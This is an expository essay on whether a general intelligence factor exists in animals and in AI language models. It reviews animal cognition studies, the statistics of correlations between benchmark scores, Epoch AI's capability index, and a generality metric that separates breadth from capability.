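Poirier and colleagues' average correlation would therefore give a first dimension that explains about 35 per cent of the variance in a battery of five tests. Researchers can report a factor nearly as large as the human one even when the correlations between tests are far smaller than in humans.

The first dimension can also account for a fairly large percentage of the differences when there is no positive manifold. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports six correlations between four abilities in pheasants. They range from −0.17 to 0.24, and two are negative. The first dimension still accounts for 35 per cent of the differences, but visual discrimination and the other abilities load on it in opposite directions. By comparison, Rachael Shaw and colleagues tested 16 New Zealand robins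 in 2015 and interpreted a first factor that accounted for 34 per cent of the differences as evidence for g.

Sixteen birds are too few to settle the matter, because chance often produces correlations of 0.25 in either direction in a group that small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that earlier bird studies typically had fewer than 20 individuals, and that in one of them 12 of 15 correlations were below 0.25. More recent results also conflict. Aellen and colleagues (2021) reported *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*, while Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) reported *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

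Unreliable tests could make g look weaker than it is. If repeating each test gave scores that correlated with the first set at only 0.5, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.185 between tests to 0.37. On the other hand, many of the tests may have too much in common. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* repeats the criticism that one mechanism, such as associative learning, might explain performance on several supposedly different tasks. If every task requires an animal to learn which colour or place goes with food, a quick learner will do well on all of them. Such learning may be useful in many situations, but these tasks can't show whether the animal is also good at problems that require something else.

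In people, g also predicts examination results. There is less such evidence for animals, and it is mixed. Male bowerbirds with higher g had more mating success in one study of 21 birds, but a study of 11 found no relationship. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that wild birds with better general performance raised fewer chicks to the point of leaving the nest. A possible reason, according to Burkart and colleagues, is that investing in general ability may leave an animal with fewer resources for other things, such as watching for predators.

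### Comparing species

Evidence for G comes mostly from primates. For *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched about 4,000 papers for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added existing data on deception. They did not test any animals themselves. Across 62 species, a single dimension accounted for 65 per cent of the differences on the five measures. Species with larger brains tended to score higher.

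In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006), Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published laboratory experiments of nine types on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. One type was reversal learning, in which an animal learns that one of two objects hides food, and the experimenter then switches the food to the other. Great apes outperformed all the other primates, and a single ranking correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings on individual tests. Deaner and colleagues' scores correlated with Reader and colleagues', which came from reports of behaviour, so the agreement is hard to attribute to the peculiarities of either method.

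For *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, elephants and birds, in the same way. In one task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. When the tube was replaced with a transparent one, the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In another task, the experimenters hid food in the same container several times and then moved it to a different one while the animal watched. Species with larger brains did better overall.

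These tasks measure self-control, so by themselves they can't show that a species is good at many things. But Burkart and colleagues compared MacLean's results with Deaner's ranking and found that one accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in the other. Only 11 kinds of primate had data for both.

Researchers who analyse individuals from several species together have often found no general factor. Federica Amici and colleagues tested 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found that neither g nor G fitted the data. *A Modular Mind?* (2012), which reports these results, also describes a comparison in which macaques and baboons differed in particular domains but not in all of them. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species with similar general ability will differ mainly in their specialities. Both points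 are reasonable, but they make the theory difficult to refute. Burkart and colleagues themselves say that with such small samples, a positive result is convincing if other researchers can repeat it, while a negative one may only mean that there were too few animals.

### Other explanations for G

Differences in research effort can create a general factor even when species behave identically. Suppose scientists watch one species for 1,000 hours, a second for 200 and a third for 50. In all three, the animals invent something every 50 hours and use a tool every 25 hours. The scientists will record 20, 4 and 1 inventions, and 40, 8 and 2 uses of tools, so the two counts will have a correlation of 1. Reader and colleagues adjusted their figures for the amount of research on each species. Such an adjustment can also remove real differences between species, since scientists may study some primates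 more because those primates do interesting things.

Differences in motivation can also affect test results. Female marmosets and tamarins have outperformed males at solving problems, but the females are also keener on food, and the males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers adjusted for how much attention the animals paid to the test, the males did just as well. Two species could differ in the same way, and the difference would be much harder to notice.

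Body form also affects how well animals do on tests. Deaner and colleagues' data included problems in which an animal has to pull the right string to get food. Gibbons did badly at these when the strings lay flat, but succeeded when Benjamin Beck raised the strings in 1967. Their long, hooked hands are suited to swinging from branches, which makes it hard for them to pick string off a floor.

The design of a test can also affect the result. An animal that chooses at random between two containers gets food half the time, which may be enough to satisfy it. Burkart and colleagues say that marmosets and squirrel monkeys try harder to remember where food is when there are many containers. They consider reversal learning a fairer way to compare species than most tests, because an animal has to learn the first rule before the test of flexibility begins. Trouble seeing the objects or a lack of interest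 in the food mostly slows an animal at the first stage. Reversal learning also had the strongest relationship to Deaner's G of all the tasks.

Even if G is real, its measured size depends on which species researchers include. A sample that runs from lemurs to great apes will produce a larger general factor than a sample of twenty similar monkey species, just as mental tests correlate more weakly among university students than in the whole population.

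### Modules or general intelligence

A dispute about how animal minds work underlies these measurements. On one view, a mind is a collection of modules that each evolved to solve one recurring problem. Modules are fast and automatic, but an animal can't use them for other problems. Some birds that store food, for example, have an excellent memory for places without being unusually clever in other ways. Digger wasps measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey into it. If something interrupts a wasp at any point, it has to restart the whole sequence.

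On the other view, animals also have general abilities that they can apply to new problems. Burkart and colleagues defend this view for mice and primates, but they treat modules as the default assumption, because general ability is harder to explain. It seems to require a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. A young animal that has to learn what to eat might starve or poison itself first. Burkart and colleagues answer that young animals learn much of what they need from others. A young monkey that pays attention to whatever its mother is handling will mostly learn about things that matter.

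Burkart and colleagues' main argument against a purely modular mind is the existence of G. The same species tend to do well on most of the tests, whereas one would expect each to be good at different things if it had evolved separate modules for its own problems. G might also arise because some lineages accumulated more modules of every kind. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely because modules need little brain tissue, whereas G increases with brain size. Their argument relies on modules still needing little tissue when an animal has a great many of them, which nobody has measured directly.

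Burkart and colleagues also warn that a learned skill can become automatic and look like a module. They call such skills secondary modules. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. If one chimpanzee has spent years cracking nuts and another has spent them learning to handle rivals, each may do well on a different test. Their scores would then show no positive manifold, even if both had used the same general ability to learn. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing animals with similar upbringings and avoiding tasks, such as tool use, that depend heavily on practice.

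*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed replies alongside the review. Arden and Zietsch (2017) put the main statistical objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. They questioned how Burkart and colleagues used g and G, what the review meant by general intelligence, and whether it makes sense to rank species by cognitive ability. Arden had reported a general factor in border collies a year earlier, so she was not denying that such factors exist. Thomson's bonds and mutualism, which produce a general factor in people without a general ability, could do the same in dogs. Another reply, *The false dichotomy of domain-specific versus domain-general cognition*, rejected the choice between the two. Burkart and colleagues partly agree, since they describe the minds of people and other vertebrates as mixtures of inborn modules and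 skills that individuals acquire through general learning.

### Generalists and specialists

Ecologists use "generalist" in another sense, for a species that can live in many habitats or on many kinds of food. Brown rats are generalists, while koalas, which eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, are specialists. This breadth across environments need not involve flexible thought. Dandelions, which have no brain, grow in lawns, pavements and mountain meadows, and cockroaches can live in many places largely because they can digest almost anything. A generalist species may also be widespread because its local populations have evolved differently, so each individual may be quite specialised.

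A species with a high G is not necessarily a generalist. Orangutans are among the great apes that topped Deaner's ranking, but wild orangutans live only in the forests of Borneo and Sumatra.

Flexible behaviour seems to help some animals cope with variety. Bird species with more reported innovations are better at colonising new places. Among the primates that MacLean and colleagues tested, species with more varied diets showed more self-control. These correlations don't show which came first, since a varied diet might favour flexible animals, or flexible animals might discover more kinds of food.

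Hernández-Orallo suggests why evolution might favour breadth without much capability. Suppose an animal is equally likely to meet each of three situations, two easy and one hard, and a brain that can handle both easy ones needs the same resources as a brain that can handle only the hard one. The first brain succeeds twice as often. Evolution would then tend to produce more animals that cope with many easy situations than animals that excel at a single hard one.

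### People and chimpanzees

Some writers on AI look for evidence of general intelligence in the gap between humans and chimpanzees rather than in g, because they think the gap is much more informative. Evolution gave bees the instinct to build hives and beavers the instinct to build dams. A person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People have also worked out the theory of relativity and sent probes to other planets, without an instinct for either. Chimpanzees are close relatives with brains about a third the size of ours, but they do nothing comparable. These writers conclude that such different tasks must have some mental work in common, and that human brains are better at it.

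Its supporters compare studying g with studying pigeons to build the first aeroplane. An engineer could measure hundreds of pigeons, find that the faster ones also turn more tightly, and calculate a general flying factor. The factor might predict which pigeon will win a race, but it wouldn't explain how pigeons stay in the air. The correlations depend on differences between pigeons, and every healthy pigeon can stay in the air.

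The animal studies support this criticism of g. The general factor accounts for roughly as much of the differences between mice as between people, and for about 47 per cent of the differences between honeybees on one set of visual learning tests. If the size of g measured breadth, bees and mice would be about as general as we are. Supporters of the argument accept g as weak evidence for general intelligence, because they think people would probably not differ in IQ if there were no general ability. But Thomson's model shows that people could differ in IQ without one.

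The positive half of the argument assumes, among other things, that the list of tasks is fair. The list may favour humans, since relativity and space probes are human achievements, and most people would not survive long living like a chimpanzee in a forest. This is probably not a serious problem, because people can learn a great many things that chimpanzees can't, and there are few things that only chimpanzees can learn. People would therefore do better on most lists that weren't designed to favour chimpanzees.

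The assumption that the gap lies in individual brains is more doubtful. Space probes are a collective achievement, like the Boeing 747 in Hassabis's argument, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or metal tools. Much of the gap may come from language and from knowledge that people pass on. When Herrmann and colleagues first compared their chimpanzees and two-year-olds in 2007, the children did clearly better on the social tasks but no better on the physical ones. This fits the idea that people's initial advantage is in learning from others. It isn't decisive, because two-year-olds' brains are still developing, and because learning from others may itself depend on general abilities, as Burkart and colleagues believe.

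The argument also compares only two species, which differ in their hands, vocal abilities, length of childhood and social lives as well as in their brains. The comparison makes it very unlikely that each human achievement has its own instinct. But people's broad abilities might come from one improved ability, from a dozen, or from an ordinary ape's learning ability combined with much better teaching, and comparing two species isn't enough to tell which.

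## Correlations between benchmark scores in AI models

Researchers have applied the psychologists' method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Scores on different benchmarks also correlate positively, and the general factor is usually stronger than the one psychologists find in people. But collections of AI models differ from human populations in ways that can by themselves produce a strong factor.

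Five benchmarks recur in these studies:

- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history.
- GSM8K: word problems in school arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval: short programming exercises.
- GPQA Diamond: very hard science questions that specialists wrote.

### The size of the factor

Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) was an early large study. They downloaded scores for 3,862 LLMs from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, including models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive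 and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the differences in scores between models.

Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of abilities (reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics) beneath the general factor. That model implied negative variances for two of the groups, which is impossible, and a general factor alone didn't fit well either. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed for three pairs of tests that were especially alike. The 66 per cent figure therefore comes from a model that they adjusted after seeing the data, although they got similar results with two larger samples.

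Several things may explain why the general factor is stronger in LLMs than in people. The tests were very reliable, partly because half of them had 300 questions or more and LLMs don't get tired. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was lower, at 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery, since none measured spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

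Nine of the 12 tests in the battery consisted of MMLU questions, all in the same multiple-choice format, so the battery was narrower than a set of 12 unrelated tests. A model that handled the format badly would probably do badly on all nine, even if it could answer questions about medicine or European history in another format.

Later studies used harder and more varied benchmarks and found similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, programming, long documents and following instructions. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in scores. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, with GPQA Diamond the highest. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) found only one factor larger than chance would produce, and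 it accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in a set of recent leading models.

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models. It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics benchmark as to its rank on another coding benchmark.

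### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence for two reasons. First, their tests included no spatial problems, and they expect general intelligence to show up in both verbal and spatial problems. Second, the scores might reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skills a model acquired in training, rather than intelligence. An intelligence test needs problems that are new to the person taking it, and an LLM's training data may contain many similar problems. Ilić and Gignac add that LLMs often fail to apply what they have learned in new settings, and make mistakes that people of low ability would avoid.

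However, the researchers also note that developers know not to train models on the benchmarks used to test them. The researchers leave the question open, and their data could not have settled it, because the correlations between exams would look the same either way. Training a model on more textbooks in every subject will raise its scores on all the exams, and improving its reasoning instead may do the same.

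### Newer models are better at everything

People who take an IQ test together usually belong to one generation, and testers compare them with others their age. AI studies often put models from several years into one sample. The invented table below, which gives the percentage scores of eight models on three benchmarks, shows how this can affect correlations.

| Model | Year | Knowledge | Coding | Picture puzzles |
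|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| B | 2023 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| D | 2023 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| E | 2025 | 90 | 90 | 35 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 70 | 25 |
| G | 2025 | 70 | 90 | 25 |
| H | 2025 | 70 | 70 | 35 |

Across the 2023 and 2025 models together, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8, and one factor accounts for 87 per cent of the differences in scores, far more than g does in people. Within either year, though, all the correlations are exactly 0, so knowing that a 2025 model is good at coding doesn't help to predict its other scores. The factor comes entirely from the improvement between 2023 and 2025.

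All eight models are also weak at the picture puzzles, but the factor does not show this. None of them passes if the pass mark is 50, even though scores on the puzzles correlate with scores on the other two benchmarks as strongly as those correlate with each other.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the effect of release date from whatever else the models have in common. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks listed at the start of this section, a single dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in scores.

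He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47 per cent (on GSM8K) and 72 per cent (on GPQA Diamond) of the differences in scores. After he removed the effect of date, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first dimension's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So, unlike the invented models, a real model that scores well for its date on one benchmark tends to score well for its date on the others.

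Controlling for release date leaves other differences that affect every score. Companies often release a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one at about the same time, and the large one is usually better at nearly everything. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54. The biggest gains came as models grew from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters.

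Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on the range of models compared. One benchmark in its comparison has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI writes in a shorter note that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Rankings from a benchmark that covers only recent models may differ much more from those of other benchmarks.

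### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Release period | Models | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks that in 2023 all the companies improved their models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, so the models got better at everything together. Later the companies specialised, for example by training models to reason at length before answering. In the last period, he sees signs of a second factor that separates models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recall.

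The last period contains only four models, and Krakauer says that this second factor can't be confirmed statistically. The drop to 64 per cent is no more certain. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, which destroys any real correlation, the first dimension still exceeded 64 per cent in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

He relies more on a comparison that uses all five benchmarks, in which the share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third. But only seven models in each of those periods have complete scores. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 across seven models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.96.

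Krakauer argues that release date can't explain this fall, because models in the same period came out only a few months apart. But the second period lasted thirteen months, while the third lasted about six. Scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year, so newer models had a much bigger advantage over older ones in the second period than in the third. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy. By mid-2024, the best models scored above 90 per cent on GSM8K and HumanEval, so the differences between them were small and depended more on chance. Both changes would weaken the correlations even if companies hadn't specialised.

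Krakauer also reports that the factor turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. The change is small enough that the old and new weights are nearly proportional. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample turns the factor by almost as much, so the result depends heavily on one model. He connects this change to models handing over routine work to tools such as code interpreters, but he also says that the benchmarks were designed to test models without tools.

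If the factor weakened as systems improved, that would be the AI counterpart of Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Hernández-Orallo looked for this effect before LLMs dominated the field, in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019). He used results from a 2015 competition in which programs played a variety of video games, and from an artificial setting in which simple programs acted on patterns of cells that changed by fixed rules. In each case, he tested whether tasks correlated more strongly among the more able programs or the less able ones.

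Hernández-Orallo didn't find Spearman's law in either setting. He also didn't find clear support for the opposite pattern, which one might expect in AI because weak programs may succeed at a few tasks through special tricks, while a program needs broader methods to do well overall. The programs he studied were so unlike LLMs that his results provide little evidence about current models. The 79 per cent in *One Capability or Many?* is more relevant, and it doesn't suggest that the factor is disappearing among leading models. It can't be compared closely with Krakauer's percentages because the benchmarks were different.

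### What remains after the general factor

Researchers can subtract the general factor from models' scores to see where each model is better or worse than its overall level would predict. Krakauer did this with his nineteen models and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

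The average doesn't support this, because subtracting the general factor itself makes the average negative. Krakauer's five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that factor, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average across the five. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average in coding therefore has to be below it somewhere else, even if becoming good at coding didn't make it worse at anything.

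The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the five remainders each have variance v, and each pair has covariance c, which is their correlation multiplied by v. The variance of their sum is 5v + 20c, because there are five variances and each of the ten pairs counts twice. If the sum is always zero, its variance is zero too:

**5v + 20c = 0, so c/v = −1/4**

The correlation to expect is therefore −0.25, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found.

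Pairs with correlations far from −0.25 are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer calls reasoning, still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which he calls execution, at 0.53. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. The reasoning and execution pairs also had high correlations when he removed only the effect of release date, which doesn't force any correlation to be negative.

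But the two groups also differ in difficulty, with GSM8K and HumanEval being the easier benchmarks. Weak models that improve gain mostly on easy benchmarks, while strong models gain mostly on hard ones. This alone would make scores on the easy benchmarks correlate with each other, and scores on the hard ones do the same, even if all the benchmarks required the same kind of ability. The groups also weren't entirely stable. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 within the second period but 0.13 within the third.

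Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied collection of benchmarks and found that the first dimension captured about half the variance. Models scored high on a second, "borderline significant" dimension if they were good at long computer-based tasks, such as operating a desktop or doing office work, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

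Earlier studies might have missed this dimension because they had few benchmarks of that kind. The result is weak because many scores were missing and Epoch AI filled them in from the scores of similar models. But it fits Anthropic's known focus on making its models good at programming and other long tasks.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI uses the strong general factor to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Easy benchmarks stop distinguishing between models after a year or two, and the index makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

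**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α (alpha) is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 per cent. If α is 0.1 and D is 140, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent, and one with 160 should score 88 per cent. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known results. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

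The formula assumes a single dimension. It has only one C for each model, so two models with the same C have the same expected score on every benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the predictions match real scores well, which is evidence that one number summarises these models well on these benchmarks. This fit doesn't make C a measure of generality, because C also rises when a model solves harder problems of the same kinds as before. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

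Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics benchmarks than its general score would suggest. Epoch AI rescales these indices to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't be used to tell whether AI is progressing faster in some fields than in others.

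The cybersecurity index required 34 additional benchmarks because the general collection contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. An index called general can therefore omit a whole field of work. This omission makes little difference to the models' ranking as long as models that are good at other things are also good at cybersecurity. But if every model had been very bad at cybersecurity, the general index couldn't have shown it.

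### Related models and deliberate training

Statistical methods usually treat the individuals in a sample as independent, but AI models are far from independent. Most of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few base models that large companies trained. Suppose a sample contains 300 versions of a strong base model and 300 versions of a weak one, and the modifications hardly change their scores. The scores then form two tight clusters, and any two benchmarks on which the strong base is clearly better correlate at nearly 1. The 600 models provide little more information than the two base models would.

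Ilić and Gignac tried to prevent this by removing models that were too similar, and discarded 85 per cent of their original sample. But their last step relied on names and parameter counts, and two versions of the same base model can have very different names. Models from separate companies are also related, because they use similar kinds of network and learn from overlapping collections of Internet text, so they are likely to learn and to miss many of the same things.

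Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. AI companies publish benchmark results with each new model and work to improve them, whereas no one designs children to do well on the Wechsler scales. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. They pay for all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

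The contingent world would have a strong general factor because some companies have more money, data and skilled staff than others, and can improve their models at more tasks at once. Like Thomson's bonds, this explanation accounts for the correlations without a general ability. The difference matters for generality because a model that improved on the benchmarks in the deep world should also improve on tasks nobody had thought to test, while in the contingent world it might not improve on those tasks until somebody worked on them.

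AlphaGo's mastery of Go didn't help it do anything else, but early LLMs overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after learning only to predict text. Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, and Epoch AI treats this second dimension in its data as weak evidence that benchmark scores correlate because developers train models in many separate skills. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance on other tasks.

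Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers haven't trained for. If scores on it correlated with the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. People might also choose benchmarks for the wrong reason, because they pay most attention to tests that the best models fail.

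### Shared failures

Ilić and Gignac say that a general factor would be evidence that LLMs have capabilities beyond narrow specialisation. Krakauer goes further and says a claim that a model is approaching AGI should be about how "its benchmark correlation matrix" changes over time. But these correlations are calculated across a population of models, so a single model doesn't have a correlation matrix.

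Haznitrama and colleagues report a real example of the problem with the picture puzzles in the invented table. Besides analysing existing benchmarks, they gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the missing shape that completes a patterned grid. On the study's picture version, people average about 81 per cent, and guessing would give 12.5 per cent. GPT-5 scored 28 per cent, and the best of the ten models scored 49 per cent.

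In another test, the models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without opening the same box unnecessarily. All ten scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the easy version when it was presented as text. When it was presented as pictures, six scored below 0.05, although two did as well as people or nearly so. The benchmarks behind the 75 per cent factor consist almost entirely of text, so they couldn't have revealed this weakness, and it didn't make the factor any smaller. Newer models may well have overcome it.

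Scores on the picture puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is weak evidence that the puzzles require an ability outside the general factor, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. The average across all three psychological tests correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86, so most of these tests didn't have a similarly low correlation.

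The general factor would also look different if the sample included people. Most people find Raven's puzzles much easier than these models did, but do far worse than GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond. In a group of ordinary people and 2025 models, scores on the two tests would probably correlate negatively, so one number could no longer summarise both.

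## Measuring the generality of a single system

A single AI model has no correlation matrix, so Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure its generality from the record of which problems it solved and which it failed. Their measure separates generality from capability. They define a system as fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. That level is the system's capability. A system that can do only simple things can therefore be fully general, as long as it can do all of them.

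The definition allows for some failures, since every finite system fails somewhere. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which fails at multiplication when the numbers are too long. People still consider it general at multiplication, but they wouldn't say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. The ordinary calculator fails when a problem is too hard, but the other fails on a whole kind of problem, including easy ones.

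### Why uneven scores are a poor guide

A simpler approach would be to measure how much a system's scores vary from task to task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example where this fails. Two systems take six tasks of four problems each, and each system solves 15 of the 24 problems. One solves two or three problems in every task, so the variance of its scores is only 0.016. The other solves every problem in three tasks, three problems in a fourth and none in the remaining two, so its variance is 0.203.

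The system with even scores fails every problem of one particular kind, however easy. This doesn't show up in the variance of its scores because the tasks mix several kinds of problem, so it looks like the more general of the two. The system with uneven scores does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as one would expect of a general system with limited capability.

Sorting the same 24 problems into different tasks would change both variances. Calculating the variance across individual problems instead of tasks doesn't distinguish the two systems. If each problem scores 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved. Both systems have a p of 0.625, so both have a variance of 0.234.

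A measure of generality also needs the very easy questions that makers of IQ tests usually drop, because failing one is the clearest sign of a gap in a system's abilities.

### From a difficulty profile to a number

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from a difficulty profile, which they call an agent characteristic curve. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give every problem a difficulty h, and plot ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves.
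2. Find the area under the curve, **Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh**. This is the system's capability.
3. Weight each success by its difficulty and add up again, **M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh**.
4. Calculate the spread, **S = √(2M − Ψ²)**.
5. Take the reciprocal, **1/S**, which is the system's generality.

The fourth step works because M/Ψ is the average difficulty of the system's successes. If a system solves every problem up to difficulty Ψ and none harder, its successes are distributed evenly from 0 to Ψ, and their average difficulty is Ψ/2. Then 2M equals Ψ², and the spread is 0. If the system instead misses some easy problems and solves the same number of harder ones, M rises while Ψ stays the same, so the spread grows.

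Spread has the same units as difficulty, which makes it impossible to compare a test of mazes with a test of memory. For that purpose there is a normalised version, which runs from −1 to +1 when difficulties run from 0 to q:

**normalised generality = 1 − S² / (Ψ × (q − Ψ))**

The table applies these formulas to three invented systems, with difficulties from 0 to 5.

| System | What it solves | Ψ | M | S | 1/S | Normalised |
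|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | everything up to 3, nothing harder | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Patchy system | 60% of problems at every level | 3 | 7.5 | 2.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Savant | nothing up to 2, everything from 2 to 5 | 3 | 10.5 | 3.46 | 0.29 | −1 |

On a test with the same number of problems at each level, all three systems would score 60 per cent. A system's average score can also change while its capability stays the same. If nine-tenths of a test's problems had a difficulty below 3, the generalist would score 90 per cent, but its capability would still be 3.

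The published formula for normalised generality also takes a square root, but the number under the root is negative for any system that does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Leaving out the root gives the range the paper describes. Taking the root of the absolute value and then restoring the sign would give the same values for these three systems but different ones in between, so readers can't safely calculate spreads from the paper's averages.

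High generality makes a system predictable. If a system is fully general, its capability and a problem's difficulty determine whether it will solve the problem. The more capable of two fully general systems solves every problem that the other solves. In real systems, the success rate usually falls gradually as difficulty rises. If the decline follows a cumulative normal distribution, the spread is that distribution's standard deviation. A system with a capability of 10 and a spread of 2 would then solve 84 per cent of problems at difficulty 8, half at difficulty 10 and 16 per cent at difficulty 12.

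A profile doesn't distinguish an unreliable system from a specialised one, though. The patchy system might succeed at random six times in ten, or it might solve every problem in three subjects and none in two others, at all levels of difficulty. Both would produce the same flat curve and score of 0. Giving the system each problem several times would separate the two cases, because the specialist would succeed or fail on the same problems every time.

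The normalised score also depends on the range of difficulties in the test, so systems with the same spread can get quite different scores on different tests. Suppose the examiner adds five levels of trivial problems, all of which the patchy system solves. Difficulties now run from 0 to 10, the system's capability rises from 3 to 8, and its spread doesn't change, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.63. Adding five levels of impossible problems instead would raise it to 0.71.

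### What the measurements found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to data on people, animals and machines. The table below shows most of their results, with the correlation between normalised generality and capability in the last column.

| Test | Test-takers | Average normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
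| Object recognition | people, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | people, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 45 Atari games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 49 other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |

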